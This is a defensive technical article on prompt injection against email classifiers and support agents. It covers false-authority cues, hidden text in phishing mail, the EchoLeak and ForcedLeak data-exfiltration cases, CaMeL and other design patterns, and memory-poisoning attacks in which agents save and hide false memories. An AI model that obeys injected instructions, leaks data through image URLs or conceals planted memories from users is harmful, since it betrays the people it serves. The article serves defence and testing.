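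*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested false authority, the cue used in the forged remark about billing. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled entries in security logs, where an intruder can write some of the fields. Each condition used 120 malicious entries. A plain command to call the entry harmless never worked, but a line that claimed to come from an administrator worked on 68 percent of the entries. Marking each field as untrusted data reduced this to 15 percent. Adding a fixed list of allowed answers gave no extra protection, since the rate was then 33 percent. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and its exact rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

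Other cues can work for or against an attacker. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. Several models sided with an answer that most people supposedly preferred, but an invented citation made the models trust an answer less. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes tests of seven language models on malicious scripts containing comments that called the scripts safe. The effect depended on the quantity of comments. Average detection fell from 67.3 to 53.3 percent when they made up less than 1 percent of a file, and rose to 99 percent when they made up more than a quarter.

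Spammers already use such cues. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. Its hidden text called the message a standard invoice notification and told the model to classify it as harmless. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports phishing emails padded with invisible newsletter copy and passages from romance novels, which make the message look more innocent.

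### A day's mail behind a threshold

Suppose 50 of the support address's 10,000 daily messages carry injected text, the injected text changes the label in 30 percent of those 50, and the confidence threshold misses 60 percent of the changed labels. These rates are within the ranges that Yao and colleagues measured.

The 50 messages then produce 15 hijacks. The threshold flags 6 of them, and the other 9 reach the wrong queue without a warning. If the threshold also flags 5 percent of the 9,950 honest messages, the clerks get about 500 false alarms a day, or about 83 for every hijack they find. If the attackers' text also asserted certainty and the results for the news classifiers carried over, nearly all 50 messages would be hijacks and the threshold would flag at most one.

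When the clerks review the 500 alarms, they also catch some ordinary mistakes, because a well-calibrated classifier makes these more often when its confidence is low. The company should judge the threshold by how many ordinary mistakes it prevents and treat the 6 hijacks as a by-product.

Many services instead act automatically on any answer whose confidence reaches a fixed cut-off, such as 0.8. Hu and colleagues tested this rule on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Under attack, 41.3 percent of the answers fell below the cut-off and went to a person. Of those that stayed above it, 23.5 percent were wrong, so 13.8 percent of all attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. At these rates, 50 injected emails would cause about 7 wrong actions and 21 extra cases for the clerks. With a cut-off of 0.99, only 37.7 percent of answers remained automatic,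 and 7.9 percent of those were still wrong. These figures assume an attacker who can query Jev repeatedly about the same question. To keep strangers from doing this through the support address, the company should never include the probabilities in an automatic reply.

### Testing the company's own classifier

The test should use the company's own mail, because the results above depend heavily on the task and the labels. The tester might take 300 past emails, 60 for each of the five labels, and include some that the clerks disagree about, since injected text is most likely to change the label in close cases. These emails don't need an agreed label, because a hijack only requires that the classifier's answer to the clean email differ from the attacker's target label.

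For each email, the tester tries each of the four other labels as the attacker's target. Yao and colleagues drew one target at random per article, which is enough to compare systems, but the company needs to test all four because far more senders would want the label "refund request" than "other". The injected texts should include at least a command, a forged note from staff, a third party's opinion and a faulty argument. The tester puts each one in the subject line, at the start of the body and at the end.

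The test needs repeated calls because some models give different answers to the same input. Lukassen and colleagues sent identical prompts twice and found that six of eight decision models repeated more than 99.7 percent of their verdicts on one set of questions, while Upstage's Solar Decide changed about one in ten. The tester can send every version five times, count a hijack when at least three answers match the target, and do the same with the clean emails to see how often the label changes by chance. The whole test takes 300 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 72,000 attacked calls, which cost about $2.40 at the message length and Jev price used earlier.

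A person then has to check whether the added text left the correct label unchanged. If the tester adds a sentence about a double charge to a fault report, "billing" may be a reasonable answer rather than a hijack. Hu and colleagues used language models for this check and discarded 28 percent of their attacked questions. Without this filtering, the measured success rate of one method, which added answer options that resembled the right one, would have been 38.4 percent instead of 8.3 percent.

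The results belong in a table with a row for each clean label and a column for each target label, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Five labels give 20 combinations in which the target differs from the clean label. If the hijack rate is 1 percent in 19 of them and 60 percent for moving a technical fault to billing, the average is about 4 percent, but an attacker who finds the weak combination will use only that one.

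The test also needs an attacker who knows the defence. A colleague or hired tester gets the instructions, the model's name, the threshold and any detector settings, and uses the model's probabilities to improve the injected texts. The tester should develop the texts on half of the emails and measure the final versions on the other half with fresh calls, so that a lucky result during the search doesn't count. The report should give the number of tries alongside the hijack rate, since the first proposal and the full search gave very different rates for Jev.

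If the company wants a confidence threshold, it should set it using honest emails that were never combined with the attacker's texts. Classifying these costs almost nothing, so it can use several thousand instead of the 100 that made the estimates for the news classifiers so uncertain. It should report the share of attacks missed and the number of daily false alarms at the threshold it will use. An AUROC alone would have made most of the news classifiers look well protected.

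The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the instructions, the labels or the model. Results from older models are a poor substitute for a new test. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated classifier from the published literature, and it predicted that plain commands would succeed 92 percent of the time on an undefended system, but none succeeded on the real model.

A test that finds no hijacks still leaves room for some. If the true hijack rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give this result at least 5 percent of the time is the solution of

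(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero hijacks in 300 independent tries are therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent. With 50 injected messages a day, that would be one hijack every two days. To support a claim of 0.1 percent, the company would need 3,000 clean tries.

The tries have to be independent, and most of the 72,000 calls are not. Five repeats of one text on one email are close to a single try, and twelve variants on the same email may succeed or fail together. Counting emails is safer, but the table has only 60 for each clean label. With 60 tries, an empty cell rules out only rates above about 5 percent.

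The rule also applies only to the kind of text that the tester tried. Fixed injections never changed Jev's answer in 10,240 paired tests. If those tests were independent, the rule would put the rate of changed answers below 0.03 percent. But the search that Liu and colleagues ran afterwards succeeded on 32 percent of its targets.

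## Limiting what the classifier's answer can set in motion

The support company should design its software assuming that senders will choose some of the labels. In the earlier example, 50 injected messages a day produced 15 hijacks. The harm from each hijack depends on what the software does with the label. If "refund request" triggered an automatic payment averaging $40, 15 hijacks a day would cost $600, or about $219,000 a year, and more people would try it once the first few had received money. If the label only opened a case, the 15 hijacks would take up a little of a clerk's time.

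### An action table for the five labels

An action table lists what the code does immediately for each label, what it does only after checking the company's own records, and what a person has to decide. Staff write the table, ordinary code enforces it, and the model never reads it.

| Label | At once | After a check against account records | Only a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | Put the message in the billing queue | Attach the sender's latest invoice | Give credit; change payment details |
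| refund request | Open a refund case | Attach the purchase and mark the case eligible or ineligible | Approve the payment |
| technical fault | Put the message in the fault queue | Link it to a known outage in a product the sender uses | Change account settings; restore data |
| abuse report | Put the message in the abuse queue | Attach the history of the reported account, if it exists | Warn or suspend another user |
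| other | Put the message in the general queue, with a two-day deadline | Link it to the sender's open tickets | Close it without an answer |

The checks in the third column work only if they use data the sender cannot write. For a refund, once the email passes DMARC, the code uses the sender's address to find the account, then reads the purchase, date and amount from the database. It ignores any amount in the email, and it accepts an order number only if that order belongs to the same account.

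Even a request that passes every check should only open a case, because somebody else may be writing from Ana's mailbox. A company that wants to pay small refunds without a clerk can send the customer a link to a page where they log in and confirm the request. The payment then depends on the login and the purchase record, and an attacker who manipulates the classifier's label can only cause the link to be sent.

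The program that opens cases should also use an account that cannot make payments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. If that account could make payments, a mistake in the action table would be enough to pay a stranger.

Some senders want a wrong label because it gets them more attention than they deserve, and they will aim for whichever queue the clerks answer fastest. The label should therefore choose only the queue, and the order within it should depend on arrival time and facts from the account. Limiting the number of cases opened automatically per account keeps one sender from filling the queue.

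Other attackers want a message to go unnoticed, and they may not be the ones who send it. Suppose a user harasses Ana through the company's product and ends each insult with text meant for a classifier. When Ana pastes the insults into an abuse report, the classifier answers "other", and her complaint sits among the miscellaneous mail. For this reason, no label in the table deletes, closes or hides a message, and a clerk reads everything under "other" within two days. A separate form for abuse reports is better still, because code can send everything from that form to the abuse queue without using the model. Phishers also want their mail to look routine, so the company should scan every message for dangerous links, whatever its label.

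### Free text is still the sender's text

Companies often want the classifier to return a summary, the customer's name or a reason for the label, as well as the label itself. The model writes these after reading the email, so a hostile sender may have dictated them, and they can hold far more text than a label.

Code can verify some of the values the classifier extracts. For example, it can check that an order number has the right form and belongs to the sender. The customer's name is already in the account record, so the classifier doesn't need to extract it. A summary can do harm, and code has nothing to compare it with.

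A classifier's answer can cause harm through the next model that reads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, another coordinated the work, and the last one sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. Every agent made its plan before it saw any data, so the planted text did not change what the first two agents did. But the coordinator pasted the summary into the sentence that gave the messaging agent its task. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request and added a step to its plan that emailed the details to the outside address.

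The same thing would happen at the support address if the code put a ticket's summary into the instructions of the agent that drafts replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed their system by splitting each message that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output.

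A summary can also do harm when software displays it. Many programs turn a model's output into a formatted page, and browsers load the images on a page automatically. If an injected email makes the model write an image address with a customer's data inside it, a clerk who opens the ticket sends that data to whoever owns the address. The ticket screen should show model output as plain text. In replies to customers, the model can choose links by number from a list that staff maintain, and never write an address itself.

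### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, had this weakness in 2025. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats and puts what it finds into a language model's input. Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider can get text into that input by emailing one of them.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Security used a single email to extract internal data through Copilot. The email was long and covered many workplace topics, so that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model read them all in one input. The email contained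 an instruction to add the most sensitive item in that input to a web address on the researchers' server. Copilot's answer included that address as an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the sensitive item to the server, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft had an injection detector, a filter for outside links and a list of approved image sources, and the researchers found a gap in each. Anything in the model's input could have leaked, including earlier chat and the documents Copilot had fetched. Ravia knew of no setting that customers' administrators could have used to prevent it.

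Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Goldman reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and took about five months in total, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long. Microsoft then repaired its servers, so customers had nothing to install, and the two companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no known exploitation. The record gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US standards agency NIST. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the flaw reached beyond the faulty component and let an attacker alter some data.

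*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in use, which is a strong word for a demonstration by researchers. Willison (2025) considered it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. The main new feature was that the victim did not need to click on anything or point the assistant at a hostile page.

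Reddy and Gujral recommend several defences, including putting tags around outside content and instructing the model not to obey anything inside them. The tags would probably have been a weak barrier here, since the email read like a request to its human recipient. Keeping outside mail out of any input that held internal documents would have stopped the attack, as would preventing the answer window from loading images from addresses the model had written.

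### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the three abilities that together make such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into stealing data, but an agent that lacks any one of them cannot leak private data to a stranger in this way. The ability to send information out is easy to overlook, because a tool that loads an image or offers a link for someone to click is enough. Most vendors fixed earlier cases by blocking the route out. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

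Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until somebody can detect injections reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes changes to records, so it also covers an injection that deletes a customer's account without leaking anything.

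The classifier has only property A, since its call contains one email and no tools. The agent that drafts replies would have all three if it read the email (A), looked up the customer's record (B) and sent its answer (C). It can't drop A, because the address exists to receive strangers' mail. It can drop B for questions that public help pages can answer, such as how to export a file.

Dropping C means that a clerk sends every reply. If the agent drafts 4,000 replies a day and each takes a minute to check, the checking takes about 67 hours, which is more than eight clerks' workdays. Meta warns that people may approve requests blindly, and a clerk who has already checked hundreds of drafts that day is likely to do so. Even a careful clerk may miss data hidden in invisible characters, though code can delete those from a draft.

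A narrower form of B is more practical. Code gives the agent only the authenticated sender's record, and the agent can reply only to the address in that record. If Ana sends an injection, she can obtain only her own data. If she forwards someone else's hostile text, the agent's reply still goes to her, and limiting replies to plain text and approved links leaves no other way for her data to get out.

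Applying the rule correctly requires knowing everything an agent can reach. Cline's triage agent could have seemed to have only properties A and C, since its job held no publishing credentials, but an attacker could reach those credentials through the shared cache. Meta notes that the rule does not prevent lesser harm, such as false statements in an agent's answer.

### Six patterns applied to the reply agent

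*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a harmful action. In some of its examples, a trusted user, such as an employee, asks an assistant to deal with third-party mail. The support address has no such user when an email arrives. If the agent planned its work from the email, a hostile sender could write the plan. Staff therefore have to write the trusted requests in advance, for instance one for each label.

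The simplest pattern is the action-selector, in which the model picks an action from a fixed list and the result never returns to the model. The classifier with its action table already works like this. The reply agent could too, by choosing one of perhaps 40 replies that staff have written. Code would then fill in the order number and send the reply.

In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. For a refund request, the plan might be to read the order, read the refund rules and save a draft addressed to the customer. The email can affect the wording of the draft but cannot add a call that forwards mail elsewhere. Code-then-execute replaces the list with a short program, which can include conditions. If the customer already has an open refund case, the program requests a progress report. Otherwise, it requests an explanation of the rules.

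Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a quarantined model that reads the email but has no tools and a privileged model that has the tools but never reads the email. The software stores the quarantined model's draft under a name such as $DRAFT, and the privileged model can tell the software to send $DRAFT to the customer without reading it.

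Map-reduce suits an agent that consults many old tickets. A separate call reads each ticket and returns only yes, no, or a fault code from a list, and a later step combines these answers. This protection ends if the later step also reads the tickets in full.

Context minimisation removes the customer's message from the model's input before the reply is written. One call turns the email into a database query, code runs the query, and another call writes the reply from the result alone. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a car buyer tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount, but the buyer's text is no longer in the input of the model that presents the offer.

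| Pattern | What a hostile email can no longer do | What it can still do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Put its own words in a reply, or start an unlisted action | Cause the wrong stock reply | Answers to questions staff did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | Add a tool call | Shape the draft, including which private data goes into it | Changing course after reading the email |
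| Code-then-execute | Add a step to the program | Shape the draft, or steer the program into another of its branches | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down beforehand |
| Dual LLM | Reach the model that has the tools | Shape the draft, using any data the quarantined model received | A planner that knows what the customer wrote |
| Map-reduce | Distort how the agent reads other tickets | Misrepresent itself, for example as relevant | Detailed comparison between tickets |
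| Context minimisation | Steer the wording of the reply directly | Cause the wrong lookup | Answers to the customer's particular points |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining patterns. Stock replies could answer the most common questions, and a plan for each label plus a quarantined drafting model could handle many of the others. Most of the patterns still let a sender influence the text of a draft. An email might lead the model to write that the company has approved a refund, giving the customer a written promise without any forbidden tool call. Code can hold back any draft containing an amount, date or link that did not come from the company's records, so that a clerk can read it. This check would miss a promise that contains none of these, so replies about refunds are better built from stock sentences.

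### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, is the best-known system built on the code-then-execute pattern. It combines the two-model split with a record of where every piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after seeing "alarmingly little progress" for two and a half years.

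Suppose a clerk asks for a reply to Ana's ticket. The privileged model reads only that request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program such as this:

```
message = read_message(ticket)
order   = read_order(account_of(ticket))
draft   = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", message, order)
send_email(to=order.customer_address, body=draft)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line and records where each value came from and who may read it. The record for the draft lists a stranger's email and Ana's order as its sources. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the call against the company's policy, which might allow order data to go only to the customer who placed the order. The call passes because it uses Ana's address on record. If the program had taken the address from the email instead, the check would fail. TechSpot explains that the interpreter can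 then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. AgentDojo is a standard set of office tasks with planted injections. Each percentage in the table is based on 949 attacked tasks.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels between agents |
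|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the third column worked like the one on the job applicants' data, through text that one agent passed to another as an instruction. The researchers set no policies on tool calls, so the results measure only whether planted text could change the agents' plans, not how well CaMeL keeps private data out of a draft.

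On this test GPT-5.5 was just as safe without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed texts, so the result may not mean that strong models no longer need it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attackers have got through every leading model in large-scale tests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program that improved its injections over six rounds, learning only whether each attempt had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a detector that had stopped every fixed attack then let 28 percent through. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, because its checks do not depend on how an injection is worded.

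### What the limits cost

*Learning to Inject* (2026) raises the usual objection to such designs. It grants that an agent that fixes its actions before it reads untrusted data is safe from this kind of hijacking, but argues that the agent loses the flexibility that makes language-model agents useful in practice.

On 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Separating the channels between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two. Policies on tool calls would probably add to the loss. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced ordinary usefulness more than any other defence on four of their five models.

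Less strict designs can preserve much more of an agent's usefulness. Progent limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a recipient, only if it traces back to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, each lowered usefulness by at most 7 points, and attacks succeeded on no more than 11 percent of the tasks in any category. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome. Two of the detectors they tried cut usefulness by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed.

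These benchmarks test general-purpose agents, whereas the reply agent has a narrower job. CaMeL's disadvantage arises partly because the program has to handle a tool's output before any planning model has seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool in both of their benchmarks. The support company owns its few tools and can write those descriptions once. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also think that an email assistant's choice of actions should very rarely depend on what a stranger wrote, so fixing that choice beforehand loses little.

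A narrow job also seems safer. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of tasks where the user told the agent to do whatever some document asked, compared with 43.3 and 63.9 percent where the user had named the action. "Deal with this email" leaves the action open, while "draft an explanation of the refund rules for this customer" names it.

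If the 13.4-point loss also occurred at the support address, roughly 540 of the 4,000 daily drafts would fail, and clerks would write those replies themselves. At three minutes each, that would take about 27 hours a day, compared with 67 hours to check every draft. The company could then require approval only for drafts that make a commitment and for changes to a customer's record, including the notes the agent keeps.

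## How stored messages change later decisions

A sender whose email cannot start a payment today may still get a sentence into the reply agent's notes. The agent may rely on that sentence weeks later, when nobody remembers the email.

### The parallel with stored cross-site scripting

Stored cross-site scripting is an older web attack with the same structure. For example, an attacker posts a review containing program code on an online shop's website. The shop saves the review in its database and displays it on the product page. When visitors open the page, their browsers receive the code along with the shop's own and run it, which can let the attacker steal their logins. The attacker acts once, and the harm falls on whoever opens the page later.

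*What If Prompt Injection Never Left* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this parallel to divide stored prompt injection into four stages. In injection, hostile text enters through an ordinary interface such as an email address. In persistence, the system saves the text, or something derived from it, in a place that outlasts the session (a stretch of work after which the agent discards the conversation). In incorporation, the system puts the saved material into a model's input in a later session. In activation, that material changes the model's answer or action in the way the attacker wanted. The attacker does not need access to the database or advance knowledge of the later request.

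Stored prompt injection is harder to fix than a malicious script stored in a shop's reviews. A browser follows a fixed grammar, so the shop can convert the special characters in each review, and the browser then displays the code as harmless text. Language models have no equivalent conversion. Stored prompt injection also survives paraphrasing, which usually breaks code, because a false claim is still false in a summary.

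### One email in March and one in April

On 3 March a customer named Ben emails to report, truthfully, that the export button has failed. He adds in passing, falsely, that his account manager has exempted his refunds from approval. The email passes the signature check and DMARC, and the classifier correctly chooses "technical fault". Ben's false claim contains no command and is unrelated to the label.

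The code saves the email in a ticket. The reply agent drafts an answer about the export button and adds to its notes that Ben has standing approval for refunds. When the call ends, the software discards the model's input.

On 14 April Ben asks for his last two payments back. The classifier chooses "refund request", again correctly. The program adds Ben's notes to the agent's input with the new email, and the agent drafts a reply confirming the refund. If only a clerk can approve payments, the money is still safe. But the clerk sees a draft that agrees with the note, and the note looks like the company's own record. Under the webhook handler's rules, the company should trust its own records over anything a sender quotes, and the note is now one of those records even though it contains a sender's claim.

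A detector that read the April email would find nothing wrong with it. The stateless classifier also worked as designed, but the reply agent has no such isolation. In notation adapted from Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, its memory and its replies are

M_i = M_{i−1} ∪ W(m_i, M_{i−1})

reply_j = G(m_j, R(m_j, M_{j−1}))

M_i is the memory after message m_i, and W gives the notes that the agent writes about that message. R selects the notes to use for a later message m_j, and G is the model that writes the reply. M_{j−1} may contain information from every earlier message, so any of them can affect reply j. The classifier's formula does not include M, so only the labels are protected from what is stored in memory.

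### Four places where the text can wait

Notes are only one of the stores that can bring old text back.

| Store | What the sender's text looks like there | How it returns to a model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Application records, such as tickets and customer files | The original message in a free-text field | An employee or an agent opens the record |
| Retrieval index, a searchable copy of tickets or documents | A passage listed beside help pages and other tickets | A search finds it similar to a new question |
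| Files, such as an agent's standing instructions | A line that the agent added | The program loads the file at the start of a session, or the agent opens it |
| The agent's own memory | A short note in the agent's words | The program loads all notes, or a search picks some |

Memory poisoning concerns only the last row, where a model has to write the note and may refuse. Ordinary code saves every ticket regardless of its content, so an attack through application records never fails at the persistence stage.

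In 2025, the firm Noma Security found ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that worked through application records alone. Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and Agentforce adds agents that employees can ask about those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its public website and saves each entry as a record of a potential customer, or lead. According to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, Noma put its instructions in the form's description field, which accepts long text. Salesforce stored the entry like any other, and the instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the lead.

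Agentforce then carried out both the employee's request and the planted instructions. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a demonstration in which the instructions had the agent collect email addresses and attach them to an image request to an outside server, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce allowed such requests only to approved domains, but one approved domain had expired, and anyone could have bought it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

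Noma reported the Agentforce flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain, and on 8 September it began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. These changes blocked that route for leaking data but did not delete hostile entries already in customers' databases, so Noma advised customers to search their existing leads. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (April 2026) reported that Salesforce had patched another Agentforce flaw, in which text from a public lead form again steered the agent and data could leak by email. Microsoft patched a similar flaw in Copilot that started from a SharePoint form.

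The same is true of the support company's tickets. An email that the classifier sorted without harm in March becomes an injection in June, when a clerk asks an agent to summarise all of the customer's tickets.

### How the stages multiply

Xie and colleagues measured each stage separately in 486 test cases. They built an agent similar to the open-source assistant OpenClaw and gave it 14 tools and simulated data from an online shop, a travel service or a financial service. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's text and could save it in one of three kinds of store. They then ended the session and deleted the conversation, keeping only what the agent had saved. A new session began with a request that contained no attack. They ran every case three times on each of five models.

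If N is the number of attempts, N_W the number saved, N_I the number that later entered a model's input, and N_A the number that achieved the attacker's goal, then

N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I)

On average, the agents saved the text in 77.4 percent of attempts. The saved text returned in 86.3 percent of those cases, and when it returned, it had the intended effect 64.6 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 43.2 percent, while the measured average for the whole chain was 41.9 percent. The two differ because the multiplication is exact for each model and scenario but not for averages across them.

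The averages hide different weaknesses, as the results for the online shop show.

| Model | Saved | Returned later | Took effect | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

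GLM-5.1 saved little of the hostile text but acted on all that it later retrieved. Llama, a small model from 2024, saved nearly all of the text but acted on little of it. Their overall rates are close, but a company using GLM-5.1 would gain most from checking how the agent uses its notes, and one using Llama from checking what the agent saves.

The failures also had different causes. When the text was not saved, the model had explicitly refused in 71.3 percent of cases. When saved text was not retrieved, the agent had not run a search in 79.4 percent of cases. When retrieved text had no effect, it was usually because the agent kept to its existing criteria.

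The support company's program loads a customer's notes every time, so a saved note always returns and the formula's middle term is 1. If the other two averages stayed the same, the whole chain would succeed in 50 percent of attempts (0.774 × 1 × 0.646). Saved notes also accumulate, while a hijack of the classifier lasts for only one call. If ten emails a day carried a false claim and the agent saved 77.4 percent of those claims, it would have about 700 false notes after 90 days.

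### Getting a false note saved

Xie and colleagues gave the agent the attacker's text as a request, which is probably an easier route for an attacker than an email or document that the agent reads while working for somebody else. Pulipaka and colleagues tested attacks through documents, pairing news articles, legal filings, code and other documents with false memories to make 700 cases. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because a false memory about the user lies dormant until a related conversation. In 500 cases the memory was meant to change how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and in the other 200, what an agent does with its tools. All the cases used one reusable hostile text, which language models had improved over many trials.

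| Model | Saved: conversation goals | Saved: action goals | Used in a related agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The first two columns apply to assistants that use a tool to save memories themselves. The rates were lower for most models when a separate program chose what to save after each conversation. An older, simpler attack, a fake user review, succeeded on GPT-5.5 in only 4.2 percent of the conversation cases. GPT-5.5 also saved far fewer false memories when the researchers arranged its documents and memory tool in the style of Claude or Gemini.

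Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that the attack works outside the laboratory, but they overstate its usual success rate because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use a single email, the closest setup to the support address. Their attack, MemGhost, is a language model that they trained on a local imitation of an agent to write one hostile email for any given false memory. They delivered each email through a real mail server into an inbox with harmless messages. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the false memory, revealed nothing about it in its visible reply, and behaved differently because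 of it in a later session.

On 56 cases held out of training, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5 percent when OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 and checked the mail on a schedule, and in 71.4 percent on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user was present and had asked the agent to check the mail, the rates fell to 75.0 and 48.2 percent. Several kinds of existing defence stopped only part of the attack.

These rates are somewhat inflated because the test left out memories that the agent would have ignored. Zhang and colleagues planted each of 200 false memories directly in an agent running on GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that produced the intended bad behaviour. The secrecy requirement has the opposite effect. When the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the success rate on OpenClaw fell to 1.8 percent, yet the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9 percent of cases. A support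 agent usually handles its mail with nobody watching, so a false memory can affect its later decisions even if the agent would have admitted to saving it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried five kinds of simple hand-written email, none of which succeeded on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. As in the tests on Jev, the failure of fixed texts showed little about what a determined attacker could do. On Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model, the plainest of the five succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases when the agent ran on a schedule.

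### Which notes come back

A planted note has no effect until it enters a model's input again. In tests by Xie and colleagues, planted text returned every time if the program always loaded the store that held it, and about half the time if the agent had to search for it. Pulipaka and colleagues used a second model to choose relevant memories for each new conversation. It picked the false memory in 90 to 98 percent of cases when the conversation was on a related subject, and in 3 to 18 percent when it was not. Some assistants skip this selection and put all saved memories into every conversation.

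Commercial and open-source memory systems differ widely in how they save and search. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them under the same attack. The researchers joined tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, into 124 runs and added 31 that began with a long history of ordinary conversations. Each of the 155 runs had between 3 and 60 task sessions. In most runs, the researchers added one hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Each new session started with only the user's request and whatever the memory system had fetched for it.

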